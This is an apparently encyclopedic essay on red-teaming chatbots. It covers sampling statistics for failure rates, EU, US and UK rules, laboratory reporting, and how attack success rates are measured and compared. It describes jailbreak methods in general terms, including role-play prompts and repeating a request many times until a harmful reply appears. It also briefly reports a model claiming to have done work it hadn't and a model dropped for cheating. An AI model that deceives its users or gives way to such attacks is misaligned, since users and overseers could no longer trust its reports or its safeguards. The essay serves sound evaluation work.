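# Red-teaming as oversight of conversational AI at scale

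## Red-teaming and the volume of chatbot conversations

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make an AI system fail so that someone can record the failures and deal with them. Red-teaming a chatbot mostly means talking to it and trying to draw out a reply it should not give. Companies red-team new models before release, and some governments now expect them to. Most of these exercises test whether a particular failure can happen at all. It is harder to tell whether the same kind of testing, done by many people following the same written rules, could also measure how often the failure happens. Anyone deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough for hundreds of millions of users needs some answer to that question.

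### A chatbot that answers questions about medicines

In a hypothetical case, a regulator suspects that a popular chatbot gives unsafe advice about medicines. A user asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and the chatbot gives the correct maximum. The user then names a cold remedy, which also contains paracetamol, and asks whether to take that too. The chatbot replies that the full dose is fine.

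Each of these messages, whether from the user or the chatbot, is a turn, and the whole exchange is a conversation. Here the last reply is dangerous only because of the turns before it, so a reviewer who checked replies one at a time might well pass it. The reply is a failure, meaning a response that breaks a stated rule on what the system may say or withhold. Withholding is a failure when, for example, a chatbot declines to tell a frightened parent to ring a poisons line.

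The regulator or the developer could look for such failures in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, such as 500 questions about doses and interactions, put in the same words to every chatbot. Red-teaming leaves more choices to the tester, who converses with the chatbot. A tester might play a patient who has lost the packet, claim that a doctor approved a double dose, and try another approach when the chatbot refuses. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) compare benchmarks to the routine tests that programmers rerun after every change, and red-teaming to looking for new bugs and then writing new tests for them.

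Monitoring starts after release. The developer checks what the chatbot tells users about medicines by reading a sample of conversations or running automatic filters over them. An audit is broader than benchmarking, red-teaming or monitoring. An auditor checks the developer's arrangements against stated requirements, such as whether the company has a rule about doses, who reads complaints, and whether engineers fixed the problems testers reported. Auditors may use benchmark scores, red-team findings and monitoring records as evidence, and may order new tests.

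### From war games to language models

Red-teaming began in the American military. Verma and colleagues recount that planners used it in Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. A red team plays the adversary and tries to compromise a system, while a blue team defends the system and fixes its vulnerabilities. The method later spread to computer security and airports.

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace chatbot red-teaming to two further influences. One is the hacker culture of the 1980s, whose members broke into computer systems as outsiders, and many of whom later became paid security red-teamers. The other is the web industry of the mid-2000s, whose companies released software faster, left less time for quality checks, and depended on the public for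 content that then needed moderation.

Language-model developers began red-teaming in earnest around 2022. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of cases published by an industry body of AI developers, describes several early exercises. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and gave early versions of GPT-4 to 41 of them, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Google DeepMind automated part of the work by having one language model write test questions for another, Gopher, and using a scoring model to pick out the harmful answers. Anthropic paid a crowd of ordinary people to attack its models in 2022.

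Singh and colleagues describe four steps that most of these exercises follow. An organiser assembles a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyses the results in order to fix the system and test later ones. Some security professionals told the researchers that probing a model for unfairness is not red-teaming at all. The word "attack" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a malicious act or only a hard test under unusual conditions. Both meanings are useful in the medicines case, because a confused patient can get the system to recommend an overdose as easily as a malicious user can.

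### How many conversations there are

OpenAI said in late September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, up from 1 billion in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The company repeated the figure in December and said it had more than 100 million paying customers, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The same summary includes OpenAI's earlier count of 100 million weekly users in November 2023. Other chatbots are of comparable size. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* that Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users and Meta AI has over a billion, but cautions that monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable. All these figures come from the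 companies themselves.

Message counts are older. In mid-2025 OpenAI told Axios that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion the previous December, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, gives the same daily volume for just over 700 million weekly users, or about 3.6 messages a day per weekly user. If that ratio still held, 1.2 billion users would now send about 4.3 billion messages a day.

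The average number of messages per user may change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who joined ChatGPT in late 2025 and early 2026 were sending 50% more messages a day after six months than when they signed up. But the service has also just gained some 200 million new users, who may lower the average. The number of messages per conversation is uncertain too. Assuming four user messages in each, 4.3 billion messages a day would make slightly more than a billion conversations, so the estimates below use one billion.

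Suppose a developer wanted human reviewers to read just 1% of a billion daily conversations, or 10 million a day. A reviewer who reads 200 in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, which is not much time for a long exchange about heart medication. At that rate, the developer would need 50,000 reviewers working every day.

### What a random sample can do

Nobody can read all the conversations, but reviewers can read a sample, just as pollsters interview a sample of the electorate. The volume alone therefore doesn't mean that testers have to provoke failures, though people often draw that conclusion from figures like these.

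Let *p* be the share of conversations that contain a failure, and let reviewers read *n* conversations drawn at random, so that every conversation has the same chance of selection. The standard error, the typical distance between the share in the sample and the true share, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, roughly 0.2 points, so a developer whose true rate is 1% would expect a sample rate between 0.8% and 1.2%.

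The formula does not include the total number of conversations. The total matters only when reviewers read a noticeable share of it, and a correction then multiplies the margin by √( (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1) ), where *N* is the total and *n* is the number read. For a small service with 100,000 conversations a day, the correction reduces the margin from 0.195 to 0.185 percentage points. For a service with a billion, the correction is negligible. Fifty reviewers can read 10,000 conversations in a day, while reading 1% of a billion in a day would take 50,000 reviewers.

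The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a failure when they see one, which is a separate problem, and that they sample conversations rather than messages. Sampling messages and then reading the conversations around them selects long conversations too often, because a conversation with twenty messages has twenty chances of selection. But these difficulties are ordinary in survey work, and developers already sample their traffic for other purposes. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) provides statistics on what people use ChatGPT for, based on a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026.

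The developer of a chatbot already in public use can measure its failure rate in use, also called prevalence (the share of ordinary users' conversations that contain a failure), directly by sampling conversations at random. Red-teaming is a less direct way to estimate it. Volume alone is therefore an argument for sampling, and red-teaming needs a different justification.

### Why testers provoke failures anyway

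An unreleased model has no public conversations to sample. A developer can replay old conversations to it, but the users' messages in them were replies to its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model strayed too often from its instructions and was inclined to cheat, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by TVN24. OpenAI had to learn this from its own trials, before the public had used the model.

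Experience with one product does not fully carry over to the next, either. Before Microsoft released Bing Chat, its first product to include GPT-4, more than 20 specialists probed the bare model. More than 50 then tested the finished application, with its safeguards in place, in weekly rounds. They had a list of known risks to work from but still found new ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

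Regulators face a different difficulty because the logs belong to someone else and are full of private matters. The *New York Times* met this obstacle when it sought users' chats as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. In its account of the dispute, OpenAI calls the request an overreach and says the newspaper refused its offers of targeted searches of a sample and summary data on how people had used ChatGPT. OpenAI also says another AI company agreed to hand over 5 million private chats in a separate case, so access is possible, at least with a court involved. An outsider without that legal power can still open an account and talk to the chatbot. A regulator can keep full transcripts of these test conversations, which don't expose any patient's history.

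One argument for red-teaming is that random samples can miss rare failures, though this argument is weaker than it seems. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains a recommendation that could kill. At a billion conversations a day, that is 10,000 such recommendations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 0.1 such recommendations on average, and about nine samples in ten would contain none. Reviewers would have to read a million conversations to expect ten cases.

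A developer can also sample only from topics where dangerous replies are more likely. If 1% of conversations concern medicines and all the dangerous replies fall among them, an overall rate of one in 100,000 becomes one in 1,000 within that group, and a sample of 10,000 medicines conversations should turn up about ten. Software can sort the conversations, and OpenAI's usage research already has a classifier that assigns messages to 53 categories. Sorting by topic doesn't help find rare failures that no topic label predicts, such as one that appears only after a user has spent twenty turns wearing down a refusal. A tester can deliberately set up those twenty turns and repeat them as often as the budget allows.

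Finally, the people most determined to misuse a system may not have started using it yet, and even a complete reading of the logs would cover only the inputs users have already tried. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that whole areas of a model's competence can stay unknown to both its makers and its users until somebody types the input that elicits them. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. Players found that the right inputs could steer the game to any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through a product meant for fantasy stories. The models of 2022 are out of date, but the argument still applies because a more capable model gives a misuser more to find.

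### Showing that a failure exists, and measuring how often it happens

All four reasons support searching for failures, but the number of failures found is not a rate. If a tester gets the double dose out of the chatbot once, the regulator knows that it can happen, and the developer has something to fix. Estimating how often it happens also requires the number of attempts that produced no failure, which exploratory testers seldom record. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a report listing twelve dangerous replies is based on twenty conversations or twenty thousand.

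The companies are fairly open about this in their own accounts. The Frontier Model Forum says Microsoft's weekly rounds of red-teaming on Bing Chat were no substitute for "at-scale measurement", although the examples testers found were used as seeds for the measurement datasets. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed its model for dangerous knowledge. It reported that the model could sometimes produce expert-level information, infrequently in most of the areas studied and more often in others. The Forum's summary gives no percentage for either frequency, so readers cannot use it to tell whether the next model is better or worse.

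Counting attempts is only part of the remedy, because the attempts must also be comparable. That requires some standardisation, but military red teams deliberately work outside standard procedure, and Singh and colleagues warn that standardising them would weaken their ability to catch an organisation's mistakes. The warning is fair for a team looking for failures nobody has thought of. The same testers can hardly measure a failure rate at the same time, because that requires a test protocol with written rules on who tests, what they attempt, how often, on which version of the system, and what they record.

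A protocol yields an elicited failure rate, the share of its test conversations that contain a failure. This rate describes how the chatbot behaves towards people who act as the testers did. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues, and the medicines case has the same limitation. If testers play a stubborn patient in forty conversations and get the unsafe dose in two, the elicited rate is 5% for stubborn patients of that kind. The test doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's real users are that stubborn.

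## What laws, regulators and laboratories ask red-teaming to do

A law may require a developer only to red-team a chatbot, or also to document and fix the problems testers find. A stricter law may also require the developer to measure how often the chatbot fails. China sets numerical pass marks, but the main European and American rules require only testing and documentation. A non-binding paper from Britain's online safety regulator recommends measuring the failure rate.

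### Europe's duty to test the most capable models

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The text is in *Article 55* of the online copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

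The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though this threshold is under review. The duty took effect in August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

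The article doesn't specify a number of attempts or mention a failure rate, so a developer could apparently comply by documenting a search for failures. However, the phrase "standardised protocols" does suggest the kind of written rules that a failure rate depends on.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply in other ways. Under Article 55, a developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers. A detailed red-teaming protocol could therefore gain legal weight if it became part of such a standard.

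The Code lists red-teaming as an example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. Signatories must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and check whether safeguards survive jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk or trick a model out of its restrictions. Testers must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and test it under conditions that reflect its expected use. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and generally requires independent outside evaluators as well.

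Several of these provisions would help anyone measuring a rate. Evaluations must have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test) and reproducibility (another team can get consistent results). Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative. The Code's own examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely", so a developer can call a harm unlikely without having counted anything.

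Before release, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results, an explanation of how it scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples give the Office an idea of what the test looked like, but they are too few to verify a failure rate. If 5% of the test conversations contained a failure, five random ones would include no failures about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The Office may ask for a larger random sample, which could be more useful. With 1,000 conversations, it could check a claimed rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, assuming it judged each conversation correctly.

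The Code is less helpful in the medicines case. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unsafe advice about paracetamol isn't one of them. Signatories must also consider risks to public health, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker chatbots can also get a dose wrong. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The regulator probably needs another legal basis.

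### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines, is more promising. On 31 August 2026 the Commission made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). These rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply, until the end of December 2026.

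OpenAI must assess and mitigate the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Unsafe medication advice fits that description fairly easily, even if a weaker chatbot would make the same mistake.

The Act doesn't prescribe red-teaming. Article 34 requires a risk assessment at least once a year that considers how severe and probable the risks are, and Article 35 lists testing algorithmic systems as one possible way to reduce them. Article 37 requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. None of these articles sets a failure rate or a method for estimating one, so an auditor could find a risk assessment adequate even if it contained no measurement of how often failures occur.

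Article 40 gives the Commission access to the data it needs to monitor compliance, and lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risk. This partly solves the problem of regulators being unable to see a developer's logs. It is unclear how far the power extends to private conversations, but even anonymised counts of conversations about medicines would help a regulator interpret its own tests.

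### American orders, guidance and state laws

Red-teaming was briefly prominent in US federal policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned it eight times (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). The order defined it as "a structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, typically under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. It directed federal agencies to write guidelines for such tests and required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government, though the results didn't have to include a failure rate. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

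In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, published voluntary guidance called the Generative AI Profile. It suggests red-teaming by experts, members of the public or both, and advises organisations to analyse the results further before relying on them. A company can follow the Profile without estimating how often its chatbot fails.

California has binding rules, though for a narrower group of products. SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals their chatbots made.

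That count is hard to interpret on its own. If referrals double from 10,000 to 20,000, the chatbot may have become better at recognising distress, more of its users may be in distress, or it may have twice as many users. The law doesn't require reporting of how many conversations needed a referral, or in what share of those the chatbot failed to make one. It doesn't require red-teaming either.

California added to these rules in September 2026, when its governor signed SB 1119. The state's new requirements for companion chatbots available to children include documented risk assessments, age checks and a published child safety policy, according to *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie. A risk assessment could draw on red-teaming, but an operator might also base one on complaints or expert opinion.

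### Ofcom's four steps

Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, goes into more practical detail. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) is a discussion paper based on interviews, a literature review and Ofcom's own participation in exercises. It describes red-teaming in four steps:

1. Assemble a team and set objectives, including the harm to test for.
2. Write attack prompts and enter them into the model.
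3. Analyse the outputs and count the harmful ones.
4. Act on the findings, for example by retraining the model or adding filters, and possibly publish the results.

The scenarios can include users who come across harmful content by accident and people who deliberately misuse the system or try to get past its filters. In the third step, teams often calculate an attack success rate, which Ofcom defines as the share of prompts that lead the model to produce the specified harm. Ofcom recommends, as good practice, calculating such rates and setting thresholds above which a team would consider the model unsafe.

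Ofcom illustrates the process with an invented social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot. The red team tests whether the chatbot produces content promoting eating disorders. Its personas include a child who encounters the subject while asking about exercise, and a child with an eating disorder who looks for such content. The team writes prompts by hand, and a language model produces variations on them, for a total of 10,000. Software classifies the replies, and the team calculates how often the attacks succeed, overall and for each technique. Ofcom estimates this would take 12 people a combined 143 working days, not counting computing costs or repairs.

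The overall attack success rate in such an exercise depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Suppose role-play prompts succeed 20% of the time and all others 2%. If half of the 10,000 prompts use role-play, the overall rate is 11%. If only a tenth do, the rate is 3.8%. With a threshold of 5%, the same chatbot would fail the first exercise and pass the second. Ofcom warns that results are hard to compare between exercises, even within one company. A threshold is therefore informative only if the team fixes the mix of prompts in advance and can justify it.

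Ofcom describes random spot checks of live replies as one of the simplest but least rigorous methods of evaluation. That judgment is reasonable if the aim is to discover a hidden weakness, but not if it is to estimate how often users encounter a failure.

The paper is not formal guidance, though Ofcom says it may consider recommending red-teaming in its codes of practice. One obstacle is that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, even for someone testing a safeguard. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce such material. Because the proposal concerned whether a model can produce it at all, measuring how often it does so would add little.

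| Instrument | Legal force | Testing | Documenting or fixing | Measuring a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding for models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing required | Required | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Required of signatories, with red-teaming as one possible method | Required of signatories | Optional, since risk estimates may be qualitative |
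| Digital Services Act | Binding for very large services | Risk assessment required, red-teaming not prescribed | Mitigation and yearly audit required | Not required |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in 2025 | Federal guidelines ordered | Reports to government required for the most powerful models | Not required |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | Suggested | Suggested | Not required |
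| Ofcom's discussion paper | Not binding | Good practice if a firm uses the method | Good practice | Attack success rates and thresholds recommended |
| California's SB 243 | Binding for companion chatbots | Not required | Published protocol and yearly report | A count of crisis referrals |
| California's 2026 rules for chatbots available to children | Binding for companion chatbots | Risk assessment required | Documented assessment and published policy | None in Ashurst Perkins Coie's summary |

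### What the laboratories report

Developers publish their test results mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These may contain striking examples, scores on difficult prompts, or estimates of how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. The scores are easy to mistake for the estimates because both are percentages.

OpenAI has published both error rates on difficult cases and estimates for ordinary use. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it scored the model on conversations about self-harm and other sensitive subjects. It had built the test around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses were deceptive in conversations chosen to resemble real ChatGPT use, compared with 4.8% for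 the older o3. Deceptive responses included those in which the model claimed to have done something it hadn't. OpenAI has since worked on predicting such frequencies before release, with a method called Deployment Simulation.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often use another kind of score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the practices of eight developers, mentions "pass@5" results from tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in five attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The score is useful for judging what a persistent attacker could achieve, but a reader who mistook 41% for the success rate of a single attempt would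 overestimate that rate about fourfold.

Outside testing doesn't necessarily make the figures independent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes outside organisations choosing their own methods, from qualitative red-teaming to automated tests, but the developer's internal experts rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports. The developer didn't log the testers' inputs and outputs, which protected their methods, although testers shared some prompts and responses by agreement. Counting the failures again later would require the testers' own records.

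### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater", meaning protection that reassures people without making them much safer. They point out that the 2023 order's definition leaves open which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, how to report the results, and whether red-teaming is enough on its own.

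The evidence comes from 104 research papers and six public cases, including GPT-4, Bing Chat and a large event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The exercises differed in almost every respect. Some expert teams worked for six or seven months, while crowdsourced testers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task. Testers short of time sometimes returned to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which left harder ones unexplored.

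Reporting was just as uneven. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in three of the six cases, and released the full set of 38,961 attacks in only one of those. None disclosed the complete cost. All six exercises found problems, but none stopped a model's release. Since outsiders also often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems, red-teaming could in effect become a form of approval.

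These findings have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They relied on public information, so they may have missed more careful work that companies do in private. The six cases came from reports and news stories and are not a representative sample. The finding about releases is also dated, since OpenAI dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own trials. In all six cases, red-teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is a strong reason to continue it.

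Some vagueness is also useful when testers are looking for unexpected problems, and some developers told Ofcom that a prescriptive standard could lock the field into one approach too early. But a developer still shouldn't present an exploratory exercise as proof that failures are rare.

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test. These include which version of the model the team will test, whether the aim is to find a range of weaknesses or to assess the risk of a specific one, what level of risk is acceptable, and whether someone else could reproduce the test. Afterwards, organisers should say who will see the report and how they will check that a fix works. The EU Code now covers some of these questions for its signatories, but their full reports go to the AI Office, so the public may see much less.

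A written protocol would address much of the criticism. In the medicines case, the regulator would write down the rule on safe doses and the instructions to testers before testing began. A second team could then repeat the test, and the developer couldn't dismiss a bad result as the work of one unusually inventive tester.

But a developer can follow an excellent protocol for testing a trivial failure and never test for a serious one. A protocol also doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. Feffer and colleagues note that internal teams may have reasons not to recommend blocking a release, while external teams may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. If a protocol is published well in advance, the developer can also train the chatbot to pass that particular test.

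People would also still disagree about what counts as harm. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what the researchers call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about the definition or the danger. A written rule makes testers apply the same definition, but people who reject that definition will also reject the rate measured with it. People agree more easily on maximum doses of paracetamol, which is one reason the medicines case suits measurement.

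### Whether testing the finished product is too narrow

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object to the focus on the model itself. They see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, because developers who only attack a finished model lose the chance to challenge the assumptions behind it. They propose red-teaming the model at one level and the whole system at another, across seven stages from the first idea to retirement.

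At the first stage of the medicines case, a red team would ask whether a general chatbot should answer questions about doses or refer users to a pharmacist. At the design stage, it might ask why the chatbot doesn't check what else the user is taking before it recommends a dose. During maintenance, it would ask who updates the safeguards when medical advice changes. A red team can't answer these questions by counting unsafe replies, although a high count might prompt someone to ask them.

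The objection is a persuasive criticism of companies that only test their models, but a weaker argument against measuring how often models fail. A team can review a chatbot's design carefully and still release one that recommends a double dose, and only testing or monitoring will reveal how often it does so. Majumdar and colleagues keep model testing in their proposal and say that much of what currently passes for red-teaming could be structured and automated. Their disagreement with people who want standard protocols is therefore partly about which activity should be called red-teaming.

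Testers can also use the chatbot as the public does, with its filters, search tools and hidden instructions switched on. This will catch failures caused by the way these parts interact, but not harm that develops outside the conversation. For example, patients who stop ringing their pharmacist because the chatbot answers faster lose a check on their other medicines, even when every reply is correct.

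## Choosing which failure rate to measure

Suppose 200 people each have five conversations about medicines with a chatbot, which replies five times in every conversation. A reviewer reads all 5,000 replies and finds 20 unsafe ones, spread across 10 conversations with 8 people. The chatbot failed in 0.4% of its replies, in 1% of its conversations and for 4% of its users. All three figures are correct, so the failure rate depends on whether we count replies, conversations or users.

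### What to fix before counting

The unit matters in published results too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four cases, or 1.2% of prompts, in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 of them, or between 0.24% and 1.2% of all responses. The rate per response would matter more to users, since responses are what they receive.

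Red teams also have to define what counts as a failure. One reviewer might count only doses above the legal maximum, while another also counts a correct dose given without a warning about liver disease. The stricter reviewer will report a higher failure rate for the same chatbot.

The failure rate also depends on the population of attempts, meaning who talks to the chatbot and what they try. Ofcom's warning about the mix of prompts applies here. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can also change the outcome significantly.

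Finally, the result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A version includes the model, the developer's hidden instructions, any filters, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Because that choice is partly random, the same question about paracetamol can get a safe answer in the morning and an unsafe one in the afternoon. A developer can change any part of the version without renaming the product, so testers should record the date as well.

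### Three target quantities

A target quantity, or estimand, is the exact rate a test is meant to estimate, defined before testing starts. Three target quantities cover most questions a regulator might ask.

| Target quantity | Definition | Question in the medicines case |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited failure rate per attempt | The share of test conversations under a given protocol that contain a failure | How often does a tester playing a patient get an unsafe dose in one conversation? |
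| Chance of at least one failure in *N* attempts | The probability that a tester who tries the same thing *N* times gets at least one failure | How likely is a patient who starts again five times to get an unsafe dose at least once? |
| Failure rate in use | The share of ordinary users' conversations that contain a failure | How often do real users get an unsafe dose? |

Red-teaming can estimate the rate per attempt and the chance of failure in *N* attempts directly, but the failure rate in use only indirectly.

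### How repeated attempts change the figure

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt produces a failure. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that *N* attempts all pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one failure, calculated as for the pass@5 scores, is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a chatbot fails on 1% of attempts (*p* = 1%), 90 attempts produce at least one failure about 60% of the time, an example that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain the formula. With 392 attempts, the chance is about 98%. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 1% failure rate even though a persistent user will almost certainly get a failure.

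When some requests are riskier than others, putting an average *p* into the formula overstates the chance of at least one failure. Suppose a test contains 100 requests with an average failure chance of 1%. If every request has that same 1% chance, about 63 of them will have produced a failure after 100 attempts at each. If ten requests have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none, only those ten will ever produce a failure, however often testers repeat them.

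Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make a limited number of attempts at each request and predict how many requests would fail if testers made more. They use a flexible curve called a beta distribution to estimate how the probability of failure varies across requests. In their model, raising the attempts per request from *n* to *N* multiplies the share of requests that have never failed by roughly (*n*/*N*)^α, where α is small when many requests have a chance of failure close to zero. If 40% of requests have never failed in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should never fail in 1,000.

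The method used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler method was off by about 12 points. The estimates apply only to the requests, model and judge in the test, so a regulator couldn't apply one chatbot's α to another. The ranking of attacks can also depend on *N*. In the paper's example, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another with a single attempt, but a higher one by 15 attempts.

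A tester can also count a request as a success only if every attempt succeeds, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does to measure how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has a *p* = 50% chance of succeeding, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time and all five succeed 3% of the time. A report that gives only a "success rate over five attempts" could mean either.

### When two rates can be compared

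Researchers often use attack success rates to conclude that one chatbot is safer than another, or that a new attack works better than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rates often don't support such conclusions.

They begin with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The trial shows directly that more of these patients survived on the new treatment. Doctors who expect the same of other patients are inferring that the result holds in a wider population. Calling the new treatment superior is a further inference, because it might have worse side effects. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would have been unfair however many patients took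 part.

An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of something beyond the test. Chouldechova and colleagues define that target quantity by three components:

- success criteria, which state exactly which replies count as failures;
- a distribution of goals, which states what testers try to obtain and how often each goal comes up;
- conditions, such as the testers' resources, their information and their access to the system.

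The failure rate being measured also depends on how testers combine the results of their attempts. In this research, an attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that worked, and a goal may count as achieved after one success in hundreds of attempts.

Comparing two rates is then meaningful if the target quantities are comparable, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and if each test measures its target accurately, which they call measurement validity. The tests don't have to be identical. A Canadian test would need different questions in English and French, but the same definition of a failure. Repeating a test can mislead if the developer has since trained the chatbot on the questions.

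Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For its own method, the study drew 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the most promising one passed. For the rival, it drew only one response. By the formula, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would almost always count as a success with 392 responses and almost never with one.

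Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition mattered by giving Llama 2 the same 100 harmful requests under 49 combinations of settings, drawing 49 responses to each request under each combination. In the larger of the two versions they tested, about 20% of single responses succeeded under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made responses more random. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance of success to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

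They then took 160 requests from another study, which had compared 17 attack methods. They gave the smaller Llama 2 each request 50 times in its original wording, at a very high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The other study had reported a success rate of 88% for its best attack on that model, and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, the result casts doubt on any elaborate method that its inventors haven't compared with repeating the original request.

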